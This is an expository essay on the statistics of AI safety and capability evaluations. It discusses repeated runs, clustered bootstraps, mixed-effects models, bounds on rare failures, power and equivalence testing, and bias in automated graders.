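Burnat and Davidson got 840 answers per model from only 20 items by putting each version of a prompt to the model seven times. Repeated runs add another level of clustering within each item. They don't need an expert to write them, as new items or scenarios do, but whether they can make up for a short test depends on where the variation in the scores comes from.

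### What extra runs buy

If each item's score is the average of K runs, the variance of the test average becomes

(Var(x) + E[σ_i²]/K)/n

Var(x) is again the variation between items, and E[σ_i²] is the variation between runs. Miller gives the example of a pass/fail test whose items have success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. Var(x) is then 1/12 and E[σ_i²] is 1/6, so the variance with K runs per item is (1 + 2/K)/3 times the variance with one run.

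| Runs per item | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance, as a share of one run's | 100% | 67% | 50% | 44% | 40% | 33% |
| Standard error, as a share of one run's | 100% | 82% | 71% | 67% | 63% | 58% |

The second run removes a third of the variance, and no number of runs removes more than two thirds.

Success rates on safety tests are rarely spread so evenly. Suppose two models each fail 5% of the time. One has a 5% chance of failing each prompt on any run, so all its variation is between runs, and ten runs per prompt cut the variance of its estimated failure rate by 90%. The other always fails the same 5% of prompts and no others, so ten runs of a prompt give the same result each time and don't reduce the variance. With one run per prompt, an evaluator can't tell these two models apart.

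In the running example, the number of scenarios limits how much extra runs can reduce the standard error. The clustered standard error of 12.5 points combines variation between scenarios with variation among the five variants of each. Extra runs would help most if all the variation among variants came from randomness between runs. Even then, five runs per prompt would lower the standard error only to 11.2 points, and unlimited runs to 10.9. Writing eight more scenarios would lower it to about 8.8.

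Repeated runs help much more if a developer cares only about these 40 prompts. The standard error then excludes variation between prompts, and its square is E[σ_i²]/(nK). Under the same best-case assumption, five runs per prompt would reduce the standard error from 6.1 points to 2.7.

### Why the runs can't be pooled

An analyst with ten runs on each of 40 prompts might treat the runs as 400 independent results. In Miller's evenly spread example, the true variance would be four times what the analyst calculated. A 95% interval for the model's success rate would be half as wide as it should be and would contain the true rate only about 67% of the time.

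*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* measured this loss of information on real data. The study compared two formats for giving feedback to AI models that edit code. Each model did 36 tasks 13 times in each format, which gave 468 pairs of runs per model. For the length of Claude Sonnet's answers, the correlation between pairs from the same task was 0.78, so the 468 pairs carried about as much information as 45 independent ones. The study's first analysis treated individual runs as the unit of testing, and a revision used the 36 tasks instead.

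The remedy is to average the runs on each item and use the average as that item's score. The spread of these averages already includes the remaining run-to-run variation, so the ordinary formulas need no extra term. But the averages can fall between 0 and 1 even if each run is pass/fail, so equal failure rates no longer guarantee the symmetry that the sign-flip test assumes.

Miller advises against reducing the variation between runs by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks its words. At temperature zero, a model that answers true or false always gives its more likely answer, so its success rate on each question becomes 0 or 1. In the evenly spread example, this removes the variation between runs but triples the variation between items, from 1/12 to 1/4, which averaging repeated answers cannot reduce. Temperature zero can also change the failure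 rate. A model that gives the unsafe one of two answers 10% of the time would never give it at temperature zero, so the test would miss the problem. Where a single word decides the score, Miller recommends using the probability that the model assigns to that word, which removes the variation between runs without changing the model's behaviour.

### How large is each kind of noise?

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Sida Wang of Meta calls the variation between items "data noise" and the variation between runs "prediction noise". Wang measured both for the difference between two models, using more than 100,000 pairs of models and settings. Wang left out pairs whose scores were so far apart that the better model was obvious.

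In these comparisons, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. Pairing cancels the difficulty that two models share but not their run-to-run luck, which averaging reduces, so the two work best together. Wang gives these figures for HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions:

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
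| Unpaired, averaged runs | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

The gain can be even larger for two versions of one model. Wang used 500 software problems to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. With one answer per problem, the paired z-score was 1.7, and averaging over five successive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

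Wang also found that with one run per item, the paired standard error, which reflects the total noise, is usually close to the standard error of a single model's score, √(p(1 − p)/n). Wang's explanation is that success rates on individual items follow a U-shaped distribution, with many near 0 or 1, and that two similar models share those rates. The average of 2u(1 − u) over that distribution, where u is an item's success rate, is exactly p(1 − p). In the running example, the rule gives 7.2 points from model A's failure rate, compared with the actual 7.9. An outsider who knows only the published rates could use the rule as a rough guide, although it ignores clustering and Wang tested it only on measures of correctness.

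On the coding benchmark CRUXEval, prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, while total noise hardly changed. This matches Miller's argument about temperature.

Averaging does much less when two systems differ in which items they find hard. In its comparison of step-by-step and direct answers, Indeed used five runs of each to estimate ρ, the share of the variance of the difference that lies between questions. The width of the interval, relative to a single run, should be

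√((1 + (K − 1)ρ)/K)

Five runs narrowed the interval by only 3% for Gemma 3 12B on maths questions, where ρ was 0.89, but by 54% for Qwen 3 8B, where ρ was 0.02. A safety comparison between two versions of one model is probably more like the Qwen case, and one between models from developers with different refusal policies is probably more like the Gemma case. Indeed suggests starting with three to five runs, which is enough to estimate ρ and decide whether more are worthwhile.

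That estimate needs a correction because averages over five runs differ from item to item by chance, even if the underlying rates are identical, so their raw spread overstates the variation between items. The analyst has to subtract the part due to runs, which is the average variance within items (calculated with K − 1 in the denominator) divided by K. On a set of 500 maths problems with five runs each, Wang found that estimates of data noise without this correction were off by about 70%, however many questions were resampled.

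### Which levels should be redrawn?

The hierarchical bootstrap redraws every level of the data:

1. Draw clusters with replacement, as many as the test contains.
2. Within each drawn cluster, draw items with replacement.
3. Within each drawn item, draw runs with replacement.
4. Recalculate the result, repeat thousands of times, and take the middle 95%.

This method counts some of the noise more than once, although it looks like the most thorough choice. A simulation compared several schemes on 200 independent items, with five runs per item and a true accuracy of 70%, using intervals meant to have 95% coverage.

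| What the bootstrap draws | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Items, each with all five runs | 95.2% | 5.9 points |
| Items, then five runs within each | 98.9% | 7.8 points |
| Items, then one run from each | 100% | 12.7 points |
| Items, scored by their most common answer | 0% | 8.9 points |

When we draw whole items, the differences between their averages already reflect the luck of the runs. Drawing the runs again adds that luck a second time. For an average, the bootstrap variance becomes approximately

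(Var(x) + (2 − 1/K) × E[σ_i²]/K)/n

With five runs, the run-to-run part of the variance counts 1.8 times instead of once. Almost all the variation in Indeed's simulation was between runs (ρ was about 0.025), so the formula predicts intervals 31% too wide, which matches the table. If most of the variation were between items, the intervals would be only slightly too wide.

Scoring each prompt by the model's most common answer changes what is measured. If a model has a 30% chance of failing each prompt on any run, it would fail only about 16% of prompts by a majority vote over five runs. If one unsafe answer in the five were enough to fail a prompt, it would fail about 83%. Either measure can be right if it matches how people will use the model, but neither estimates the failure rate of a single answer.

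For a claim about new scenarios, the bootstrap should redraw whole scenarios and keep everything inside each one unchanged. In the running example, also redrawing the prompts within each scenario would raise the standard error from 12.5 to 13.6 points. That is close to the 13.3 points from the formula with the 8/7 correction, but only by coincidence, and it is better to make the small-sample corrections directly.

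For a claim about a fixed list of prompts, the bootstrap should resample only the runs within each prompt. Because each prompt has only a few runs, the bootstrap understates the variance, so it is safer to use the variance formula that divides by K − 1, where K is the number of runs per prompt.

### METR's time horizons

METR, an organisation that tests how well AI models work on their own, uses the full hierarchical bootstrap for its best-known measure. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. Kwa (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure with intervals from redrawing task families, then tasks, then attempts. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a suite of about 230 tasks in 80 families, with typically eight attempts at each task.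 For every resample, METR refits the curve

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls with length.

The number of tasks matters far more here than the number of attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If success rates in the mixed third were spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 78% of the variance in individual results would lie between tasks, and making six attempts per task instead of one would reduce the variance of the average score by less than a fifth.

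In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take humans at least eight hours. This narrowed the interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon from 110–1,268 minutes to 170–729 minutes. But a stronger model soon reached the limit of what the suite could measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

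Because of double counting, METR's intervals should be slightly too wide for the variation they cover. Redrawing attempts probably widens them by only a few per cent, because most of the variation is between tasks. The intervals also omit other sources of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans widens the intervals by 14%. METR also found that other reasonable choices of curve lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%.

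We also can't tell from these intervals whether one model beats another. METR resamples separately for each model, even though the models attempt mostly the same tasks. The intervals for GPT-5 (117–480 minutes) and Claude Opus 4.5 (170–729) overlap heavily, but part of each interval's width comes from the choice of tasks, which affects both models alike. A better comparison would draw the same task families for both models in each resample and record the ratio of their time horizons.

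METR faced the same issue when it changed its testing software. The horizons under the old and new software fell well within each other's intervals, but METR noted that intervals that allow for a new set of tasks overstate the variation between runs on the same tasks. In paired tests across tasks, two of five models, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher under the old software.

### Modelling every level at once

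Mixed-effects models estimate the variation at each level instead of averaging over it or redrawing it. For pass/fail results, one such model is

log(p/(1 − p)) = μ + α_m + u_c + δ_i + v_cm + w_im

where p is the probability that model m fails item i of cluster c on a single run. The term α_m is the model's overall tendency to fail. The terms u_c and δ_i describe how hard the cluster and the item are for every model, while v_cm and w_im describe any extra trouble that this particular model has with them. The last four terms are random effects, which means that the analysis treats them as draws from normal distributions and estimates how spread out those distributions are.

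This leads to partial pooling, which moves the estimate for each cluster or item towards the overall average, and moves it further when there is less data. In the running example, model A's failure rate is 80 points higher than B's in scenario 1 and 40 points lower in scenario 8. A linear version of the model, fitted to the per-item differences, shrinks these gaps to about 67 points higher and 28 points lower. Five prompts per scenario are weak evidence for such extreme values, so the shrunken figures are better guesses of the gaps on further variants of those scenarios.

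When every scenario has the same number of prompts and runs, the linear mixed model gives the same overall gap, standard error and p-value as the t-test on scenario averages.

Omitting a random effect can inflate the standard error of a comparison. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six AI models on 1,497 questions in 14 subjects. A statistical model with a random effect for subject but none for question gave a standard error of 1.57 points for the difference between two AI models. Adding the question effect lowered it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from a paired test.

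But the only difficulty terms in that statistical model, u_c and δ_i, are shared by all the AI models, so they cancel when we subtract one AI model's score from another's. The statistical model therefore treats the differences as independent even within a cluster. In the running example, it would give a standard error of 7.9 points, the same as if we ignored the grouping by scenario. To compare two AI models on new scenarios, we also need v_cm, which allows the gap between them to vary from one scenario to the next.

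### What the models gain and what they assume

NIST's main evidence for mixed models comes from 22 AI models and three public benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Keller and colleagues found that mixed models gave about the same accuracy estimates as simple averages, but with narrower intervals for the wider population of questions. NIST says this precision depends on extra assumptions and on specifying the mixed model well. The mixed model also provides some ways to check those assumptions.

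Separating the variation within questions from the variation between them helps show whether to add runs or questions. The AI models averaged about 83% on two sets of questions, one about simple tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. They answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their success varied more across the table questions. An evaluator who wanted more precision would therefore gain more from repeating the logic questions and from adding new table questions.

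The AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* software package fits Bayesian versions of these models, which also place a prior on the size of each kind of variation. In one of three test cases, the institute compared two AI models across several subject areas and found differences similar to those from t-tests. In another, which tested AI agents, many tasks were always or never solved, and a beta-binomial model, which lets success rates vary around their average, fitted better than one that treats all attempts as independent. The institute argues that the package allows reliable evaluation with smaller data sets. But all three cases use public benchmarks, where the true rates are unknown, so they can't establish whether the package's intervals have the right coverage.

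Another difficulty is that α_m describes a typical item instead of the average over items. Suppose the typical prompt has a failure rate of 1%, and prompts vary around it with a standard deviation of 3 on the model's log-odds scale. The average failure rate is then about 9%, because a few vulnerable prompts produce most of the failures. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes a similar point about time horizons. Allowing tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty lowers the horizon at which models succeed 80% of the time by roughly a factor of ten. To compare failure rates, an analyst should convert the fitted log-odds into probabilities and average them over items.

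Predicting held-out data is a good way to judge whether added complexity is worthwhile. METR left out one task family at a time and predicted its results from the others. A single slope β for all AI models predicted better than a separate slope for each. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used a more flexible link between human time and difficulty, and the resulting horizon estimates predicted held-out data better than the original ones.

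When two AI models have answered the same items the same number of times, I expect a mixed model to have little benefit over a test on averages. A mixed model is more useful when the numbers of runs are unequal, when many AI models share the items, or when the evaluator wants to know which scenarios produce the gap between models.

### When both approaches use the same data

The code-review study compared three ways of handling repeated runs. Its main analysis averaged the runs for each task and applied a sign-flip test to the task averages. As a check, it also fitted mixed models to the individual runs, always allowing the effect of the feedback format to vary between tasks. The mixed models gave the same significance result as the main analysis in 80 of 89 comparisons, including all 26 in the main experiment. A second check, which used cluster-robust standard errors, matched in 73 of 89.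 Its standard errors for token counts were wide, and it didn't confirm the token savings that the other two methods found for the Claude models.

The agreement is reassuring, but fitting the mixed models was difficult. In 82% of the combinations of model, task and format in the main experiment, the runs were either all correct or all incorrect. The study used a linear model on the grounds that a logistic one couldn't be estimated from such data, but a linear model's assumptions about errors can't hold for 0/1 results. Of 39 models for token counts, nine failed to converge. Of 89 linear mixed models, 42 were "singular", usually because the software estimated that some variation was zero or that two random effects were perfectly correlated. Mandujano Reyes warns that such a fit can treat clustered data as unclustered without warning. Safety tests are likely to cause the same problems because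 most of their items never produce a failure.

Six of the nine disagreements concern one small model, Llama 3.1. It was never correct with one version of the feedback and was correct in 8.5% of runs with another. All the successes were on nine of the 18 tasks. Nine differences in the same direction give a sign-flip p-value of 2/512, or 0.004, before any correction for multiple tests. The difference was not significant in the mixed models, which also account for how much the effect varies between tasks. The study concludes that the evidence for this effect is not strong.

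Another reason for caution is that the tasks came from shared templates, so the nine tasks may be closer to a few independent observations than to nine. Both analyses treat tasks as independent, and their agreement in the other 80 comparisons therefore doesn't rule out a shared error.

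## What can be concluded when failures are rare?

Suppose a third model, C, answers the 40 prompts of the running example and fails none. The ordinary and bootstrap 95% intervals for its failure rate both run from 0% to 0%. But a model that fails 5% of such prompts would pass all 40 about 13% of the time.

### The exact interval and the rule of three

The Clopper-Pearson interval keeps every failure rate that could plausibly have produced the observed result. A model with failure rate p passes n independent items with probability (1 − p)^n, so for model C the upper end solves

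(1 − p)^40 = 0.025

which gives 8.8%. The Wilson interval also ends at 8.8%, and the Bayesian interval that Bowyer and colleagues recommend ends at 8.6%, so the choice between the three hardly matters here.

The 0.025 on the right reserves half of the 5% error for the lower end of the interval. With no failures the lower end is zero anyway, so an analyst who only wants an upper bound can use the whole 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

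n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% bound is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. For 40 items, the rule gives 7.5%, and the exact bound is 7.2%. For a 99% bound, the 3 is replaced with 4.6.

Medical researchers have used the rule since at least 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, mainly for side effects that no trial participant had. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, for example, based its sample size of 1,250 patients on how many could feasibly be recruited in two years. It used the rule to show that if none of them had liver problems, the true rate would be below 2.4 in 1,000.

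Repeated runs tighten the bound only for the prompts on the list. If model C answered each prompt ten times and never failed, its average failure rate on those 40 prompts would be below about 0.75%. For new prompts the bound would still be 7.2%, because the test might have missed prompts that make the model fail every time.

### When the 40 items are 8 scenarios

If the five variants of a scenario always gave the same result, the 40 prompts would provide only as much information as eight independent ones, and the upper bound would rise from 7.2% to 31%. The correct bound is probably somewhere in between, depending on ρ, the correlation within scenarios. The analyst can't estimate ρ from model C's results, because without any failures they have no variation, and has to take it from other models or assume a value.

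With ρ = 0.5, the design effect for five variants is 3. Dividing 40 by 3 gives an effective sample size of 13.3, for which the exact formula gives a bound of 20%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) warns that this is a rough approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model. For model C, the beta-binomial bound is about 16%, still more than twice the bound for independent items.

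### How much a clean result is worth

Kaur also calculates how often an unsafe model would get through a test without a failure. The table extends those figures to a test of 40 items.

| True failure rate | 40 items | 520 items | 2,100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 96.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Zero failures on all 520 would be good evidence against a failure rate of 1%, but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.1%. Kaur makes the same point with likelihood ratios. Zero failures on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%.

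Adding prompts is an inefficient way to learn about rare failures, and a test that is better at finding them may take less effort. Suppose a team of expert attackers would succeed against 90% of models that have a dangerous weakness and 10% of models that are acceptably safe. A failed campaign would be nine times as likely for a safe model as for one with the weakness. By Kaur's calculation, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to favor a failure rate of 0.05% over 0.1% as strongly. But the 90% and 10% are invented, and to measure the 90% a developer needs a model known to have the weakness. The whole campaign also counts as one trial, however many prompts the attackers try.

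### Comparing two models that rarely fail

If all *d* discordant items favour the same model, the exact McNemar (sign-flip) test gives a two-sided p-value of 2/2^d. Five such items give 0.0625 and six give 0.031, so fewer than six cannot reach 0.05, even if both models passed thousands of other items. Five are enough for a one-sided test. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-sided test to check whether a cheaper version of a model has lost accuracy. This is reasonable if the analyst decided beforehand to look only for deterioration.

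In the earlier case, model A fails 10% of items, model B fails 2%, and B never fails an item that A passes. With 40 items, the exact test would detect this fivefold difference only about 10% of the time, and whenever it did, the observed gap would be too large. The true gap is 8 percentage points, but a significant result requires at least six discordant items, which is a gap of 15 points.

Since items that both models pass add nothing to the test, Kübler and colleagues recommend leaving out items on which the models are unlikely to differ. They cut a large knowledge benchmark by almost half while keeping most of the items that mattered to the test. I would be wary of doing this on a safety test because it could remove prompts that the old model easily refused. If the new model fails one of those prompts, it has developed a new problem, which is what the comparison is meant to find.

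### How many items are enough?

For two models tested on separate sets of independent items, the usual formula for the number of items per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B))/(p_A − p_B)²

The 1.96 sets the false positive rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. Distinguishing a 20% failure rate from a 10% one takes about 200 items per model. Distinguishing 2% from 1% takes about 2,300, because the squared gap is 100 times smaller while the variance is only about eight times smaller. If the items are clustered with a design effect of 3, this rises to about 6,900 items per model, or nearly 1,400 scenarios with five variants each.

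Existing safety benchmarks are much smaller. Kaur simulated eight of them, assuming that one model fails 1% of prompts and the other 0.5%. The power of a one-sided test ranged from 15% on the smallest benchmark (250 prompts) to 59% on the largest (2,100 prompts), and was 23% on AdvBench.

Pairing reduces the number of items required if the models tend to fail the same items. The variance term in the formula becomes *d* − δ², where *d* is now the share of discordant items and δ is the difference between the models' failure rates. The table uses this formula for failure rates of 2% and 1%.

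| Failures of the safer model that the other shares | Discordant items | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| Only by chance | 3.0% | 2,300 |
| Half | 2.0% | 1,600 |
| All | 1.0% | 780 |

In the first row, pairing saves only the work of writing a second set of prompts. Even in the last row, the test needs enough items to produce about eight discordant ones on average, because it requires at least six and the number varies by chance. If an evaluator planning a safety comparison expects fewer than eight discordant items, the exact test can't have 80% power, however lopsided the results.

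Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, turn the calculation round to get the smallest gap that a test of a given size can reliably detect:

smallest gap ≈ 2.8 × √(d/n)

With 40 items, 5% of them discordant, this gives 9.9 points. But the gap can't exceed the share of discordant items, which is 5 points here, so no possible difference would be detectable 80% of the time. Zhuang and colleagues recommend fixing *d* and *n* before the test, then publishing the number of discordant items in each direction so readers can check the assumption. They couldn't publish these counts for their own pilot study because they hadn't kept the results for each item.

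### Calculating power by simulation

Formulas like these rely on the normal curve, which is a poor guide when only a handful of items are discordant. An alternative is to simulate the planned test. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe a general procedure, which for two models on the same items works like this:

1. Choose the probability that only A fails an item, that only B does, and that the results agree.
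2. Draw an artificial test of n items from these probabilities.
3. Run the significance test that the real evaluation will use.
4. Repeat thousands of times. The power is the share of artificial tests with a significant result in the right direction.

If the true probabilities equalled the shares in the running example (22.5% and 5%), the exact test would have about 47% power. The normal approximation for the paired z-test gave about 60%. For clustered items, step 2 should first draw a set of probabilities for each scenario and then draw the variants. The inputs are guesses, so it makes sense to try several values.

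Card and colleagues gave an early warning that language-model research was neglecting statistical power. They examined published improvements on standard language tasks and estimated that only 46% of the comparisons had adequate power. On the smallest data set, which had 147 items, the test could reliably detect only improvements of about 5.3 points or more, while the average claimed improvement was 1.7 points.

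Tools have improved since then. For example, *evalci* calculates power by formula or by a simulation in which some items are hard for both models. However, *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) still describes sample-size planning as rare in language-model evaluation, where researchers usually use however many items a data set contains.

### "No significant difference" does not mean equally safe

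Suppose a developer replaces model B with model A. The exact test gives p = 0.065, so the developer could report no significant difference in safety, even though the same data are compatible with A being more than 30 points worse. A smaller evaluation would have been even more likely to give a nonsignificant result.

Two models that both pass all 40 prompts may still have different failure rates. The Bonett-Price interval for the difference runs from −6.6 to 6.6 percentage points, even if we treat the prompts as independent.

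To support a claim of equal safety, the developer has to reject the hypothesis that the models differ by at least some margin *m*. This is called an equivalence test. The usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST), checks separately that the difference is below +m and above −m, each at the 5% level. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −m and +m. A non-inferiority test makes only the first check, which is enough to claim that a new model is no less safe than its predecessor.

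Now suppose that B replaces A, and that the developer decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 5 points in the failure rate. B's observed rate is 17.5 points lower than A's. If the prompts were independent, the one-sided 95% upper limit for B's rate minus A's would be −4.5 points, and B would pass easily. A t-test on the scenario averages gives a limit of +7.8 points, so B does not pass. Although B failed fewer than half as many prompts as A, eight scenarios are too few to show that it is no more than 5 points worse on new scenarios.

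The developer has to set the margin before seeing the results. Otherwise, a developer who has seen the limit of 7.8 points could choose a margin of 8 points in order to declare the models equivalent. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates its margins from the data, but it uses them as "exclusion bounds" to rule out larger effects and does not claim equivalence.

The margin also has to suit the failure rate. If the old model fails 1% of items, a margin of 2 percentage points would let the rate triple. A margin of half a point is more defensible, but it requires about 4,900 independent items if 2% of items are discordant, even when the two models are equally safe.

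### Equivalence claims in practice

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model (one stored at lower numerical precision to save memory) performs as well as the original. None had a margin (the largest difference that would still count as equivalent) set in advance. The paper also compared compressed and original models item by item in 1,707 public results. The two models had identical scores in 145 of these results but got different items right in 128 of the 145. Only 17% of the newer results were strong enough to show equivalence within 2 points, and 6% showed a significant difference. Most of the rest supported neither conclusion.

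Singh's formula for the number of items needed is

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × d/m²

With 12% of items discordant and a 2-point margin, the formula gives 1,855 items. Singh presents this as the sample size for an equivalence test with 80% power, but the 0.84 in the formula is correct only for a non-inferiority test. An equivalence test has to rule out a difference larger than the margin in both directions, so with 1,855 items it would declare two equally accurate models equivalent only about 60% of the time. Replacing 0.84 with 1.28 restores 80% power and raises the requirement to about 2,570 items.

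In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) set an equivalence margin of 2 points either way before testing. The study scored more than 60,000 answers from six models on four safety benchmarks, with and without scaffolds, the software that turns a model into an agent. Two of the three scaffolds lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. That effect was statistically significant and also small enough to count as equivalent, because a large test can show both that a difference is real and that it is small.

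An average can still hide large differences. The third scaffold lowered the pooled score by 7.3 points, but on one benchmark it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A developer who wants to claim equivalence for a particular model and kind of harm has to test that combination.

### Bounds on very rare harmful outputs

A failure rate of one in a million is very unlikely to show up in a test of a few thousand runs, but at a million requests a day it would produce about one harmful answer daily. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer. When 10,000 answers to each request were randomly sampled, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them.

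To avoid drawing so many answers, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, sample from the altered model, and give each harmful answer the weight

(probability under the original model)/(probability under the altered model)

The average weight, counting safe answers as zero, estimates the original model's failure rate on that request. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, but it requires access to the model's parameters. The estimate also comes with no guarantee, and it will usually be too low if the altered model rarely produces some kind of harmful answer that the original can give.

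*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) does give a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token, so its possible answers form a branching tree. The paper's algorithm searches the branches most likely to turn harmful and, whenever a partial answer is already harmful, adds that branch's probability to a running total. The search never covers the whole tree, so the total can't exceed the true probability of a harmful answer. A poor search makes the bound less useful, but the bound still holds.

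For one request about explosives, the method proved that Llama 3.2 3B would give a flagged answer at least 4 times in 10 million. With the same computing budget, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, and the Clopper-Pearson interval ran from 0% to 5.2%.

The guarantee covers one prompt, one set of sampling settings and one definition of harm, which in this experiment was any answer containing a word from a short list. It is also only a lower bound, so it can disprove a claim that a model never gives a certain kind of answer, but it can't show that the model is safe. It can't rank two models either, because the search may have been less successful for the model with the smaller bound. Nazeri and colleagues leave extending the guarantee to a whole distribution of prompts for future work.

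That extension matters because small changes in wording have large effects. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways without trying to trick the model being tested. Rewording one request raised Phi-4's estimated failure rate from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. They then used the estimates from 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the highest failure rates among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both groups. The forecast therefore worked for new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting failures on new kinds of requests.

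## Which errors can no resampling method correct?

The methods so far all start from a table of results and estimate how much it would change with other items or runs. They assume that each result is correct and that both models faced the same conditions. If a grader overlooks some of model B's failures, those failures are missing from the table and from every table we make by redrawing or flipping its rows. An error that affects all items alike adds no variation, so it doesn't widen the interval.

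Suppose models A and B both fail 20% of prompts, and the grader catches all of A's failures but misses a quarter of B's. The measured failure rates then average 20% for A and 15% for B. The table shows the typical result for tests of different sizes, assuming independent items and no relation between the two models' failures.

| Items | Measured gap | 95% interval | Chance of a significant result |
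|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 points | −12 to 22 | 9% |
| 400 | 5 points | −0.3 to 10.3 | 46% |
| 4,000 | 5 points | 3.3 to 6.7 | almost 100% |

Collecting more items makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias. With 40 items, random variation hides the bias, but with 4,000, the interval excludes the true gap of zero and nearly all test results indicate that B is safer.

### How grading errors become a gap between models

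Let α be a model's true failure rate, *c* the share of its failures that the grader catches, and *f* the share of its safe answers that the grader wrongly flags. The expected measured rate, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write it in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, is

cα + f(1 − α)

In their example, two models both have a true failure rate of 50%, and the grader is right about 80% of each model's answers, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the grader catches 76% of the first model's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its safe answers. For the second model, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. Reporting a grader's overall accuracy, even separately for each model, is therefore not enough.

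If a grader catches the same fraction *c* of failures and wrongly flags the same fraction *f* of safe answers for both models, equally safe models still look equally safe, but a real gap shrinks to (*c* − *f*) times its true size. False alarms distort the ratio between the models' failure rates most when failures are rare. With true rates of 2% and 1%, a grader that catches 90% of failures and flags 3% of safe answers would report about 4.7% and 3.9%, so the first model's failure rate would look about 1.2 times the second's instead of twice as high.

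Graders have several known biases that could affect one model more than another. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists preferences based on an answer's position, length, and style, and a preference for models related to the grader. Position bias occurs only when a grader compares two answers side by side, and repeating the comparison with the order reversed exposes it. Reversing the order doesn't expose the other three biases, because they don't depend on it.

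*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example, re-examining a comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. With an automated grader, the failure rates were about 12.5% for o1 and 21.1% for Claude (p ≈ 0.004). With human labels, they were 8% and 10% (p ≈ 0.38). Most of the apparent gap came from the grader, which wrongly marked responses from both models as failures, and did so more often for Claude.

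In a larger check on more than five million answers from 25 models, Beyer and colleagues found that the failure rates from two popular graders differed by up to 24 points, depending on the model. At least one grader must have been wrong, but we can't tell which without human labels.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) has human labels for 6,642 answers that an automated grader had flagged as harmful. People judged only 1,437 of them (22%) to be harmful. Four other graders did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these answers, and their accuracy varied with the model and the topic. This test is harder than ordinary use because it includes only answers that had already triggered one grader, which leaves out the easy refusals. The paper suggests multiplying a measured rate by the share of flagged answers that people confirm. This corrects for false alarms but not for missed failures,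 because nobody labelled the answers that the grader had passed.

### Why high agreement with people is not enough

Evaluators often justify an automated grader by its agreement with human raters, commonly measured with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. In the opening example, the grader is wrong about only 2.5% of answers and its κ is 0.92. Researchers conventionally call anything above 0.8 "almost perfect". The grader still produces a false difference in almost every large test, because all its errors favour the same model.

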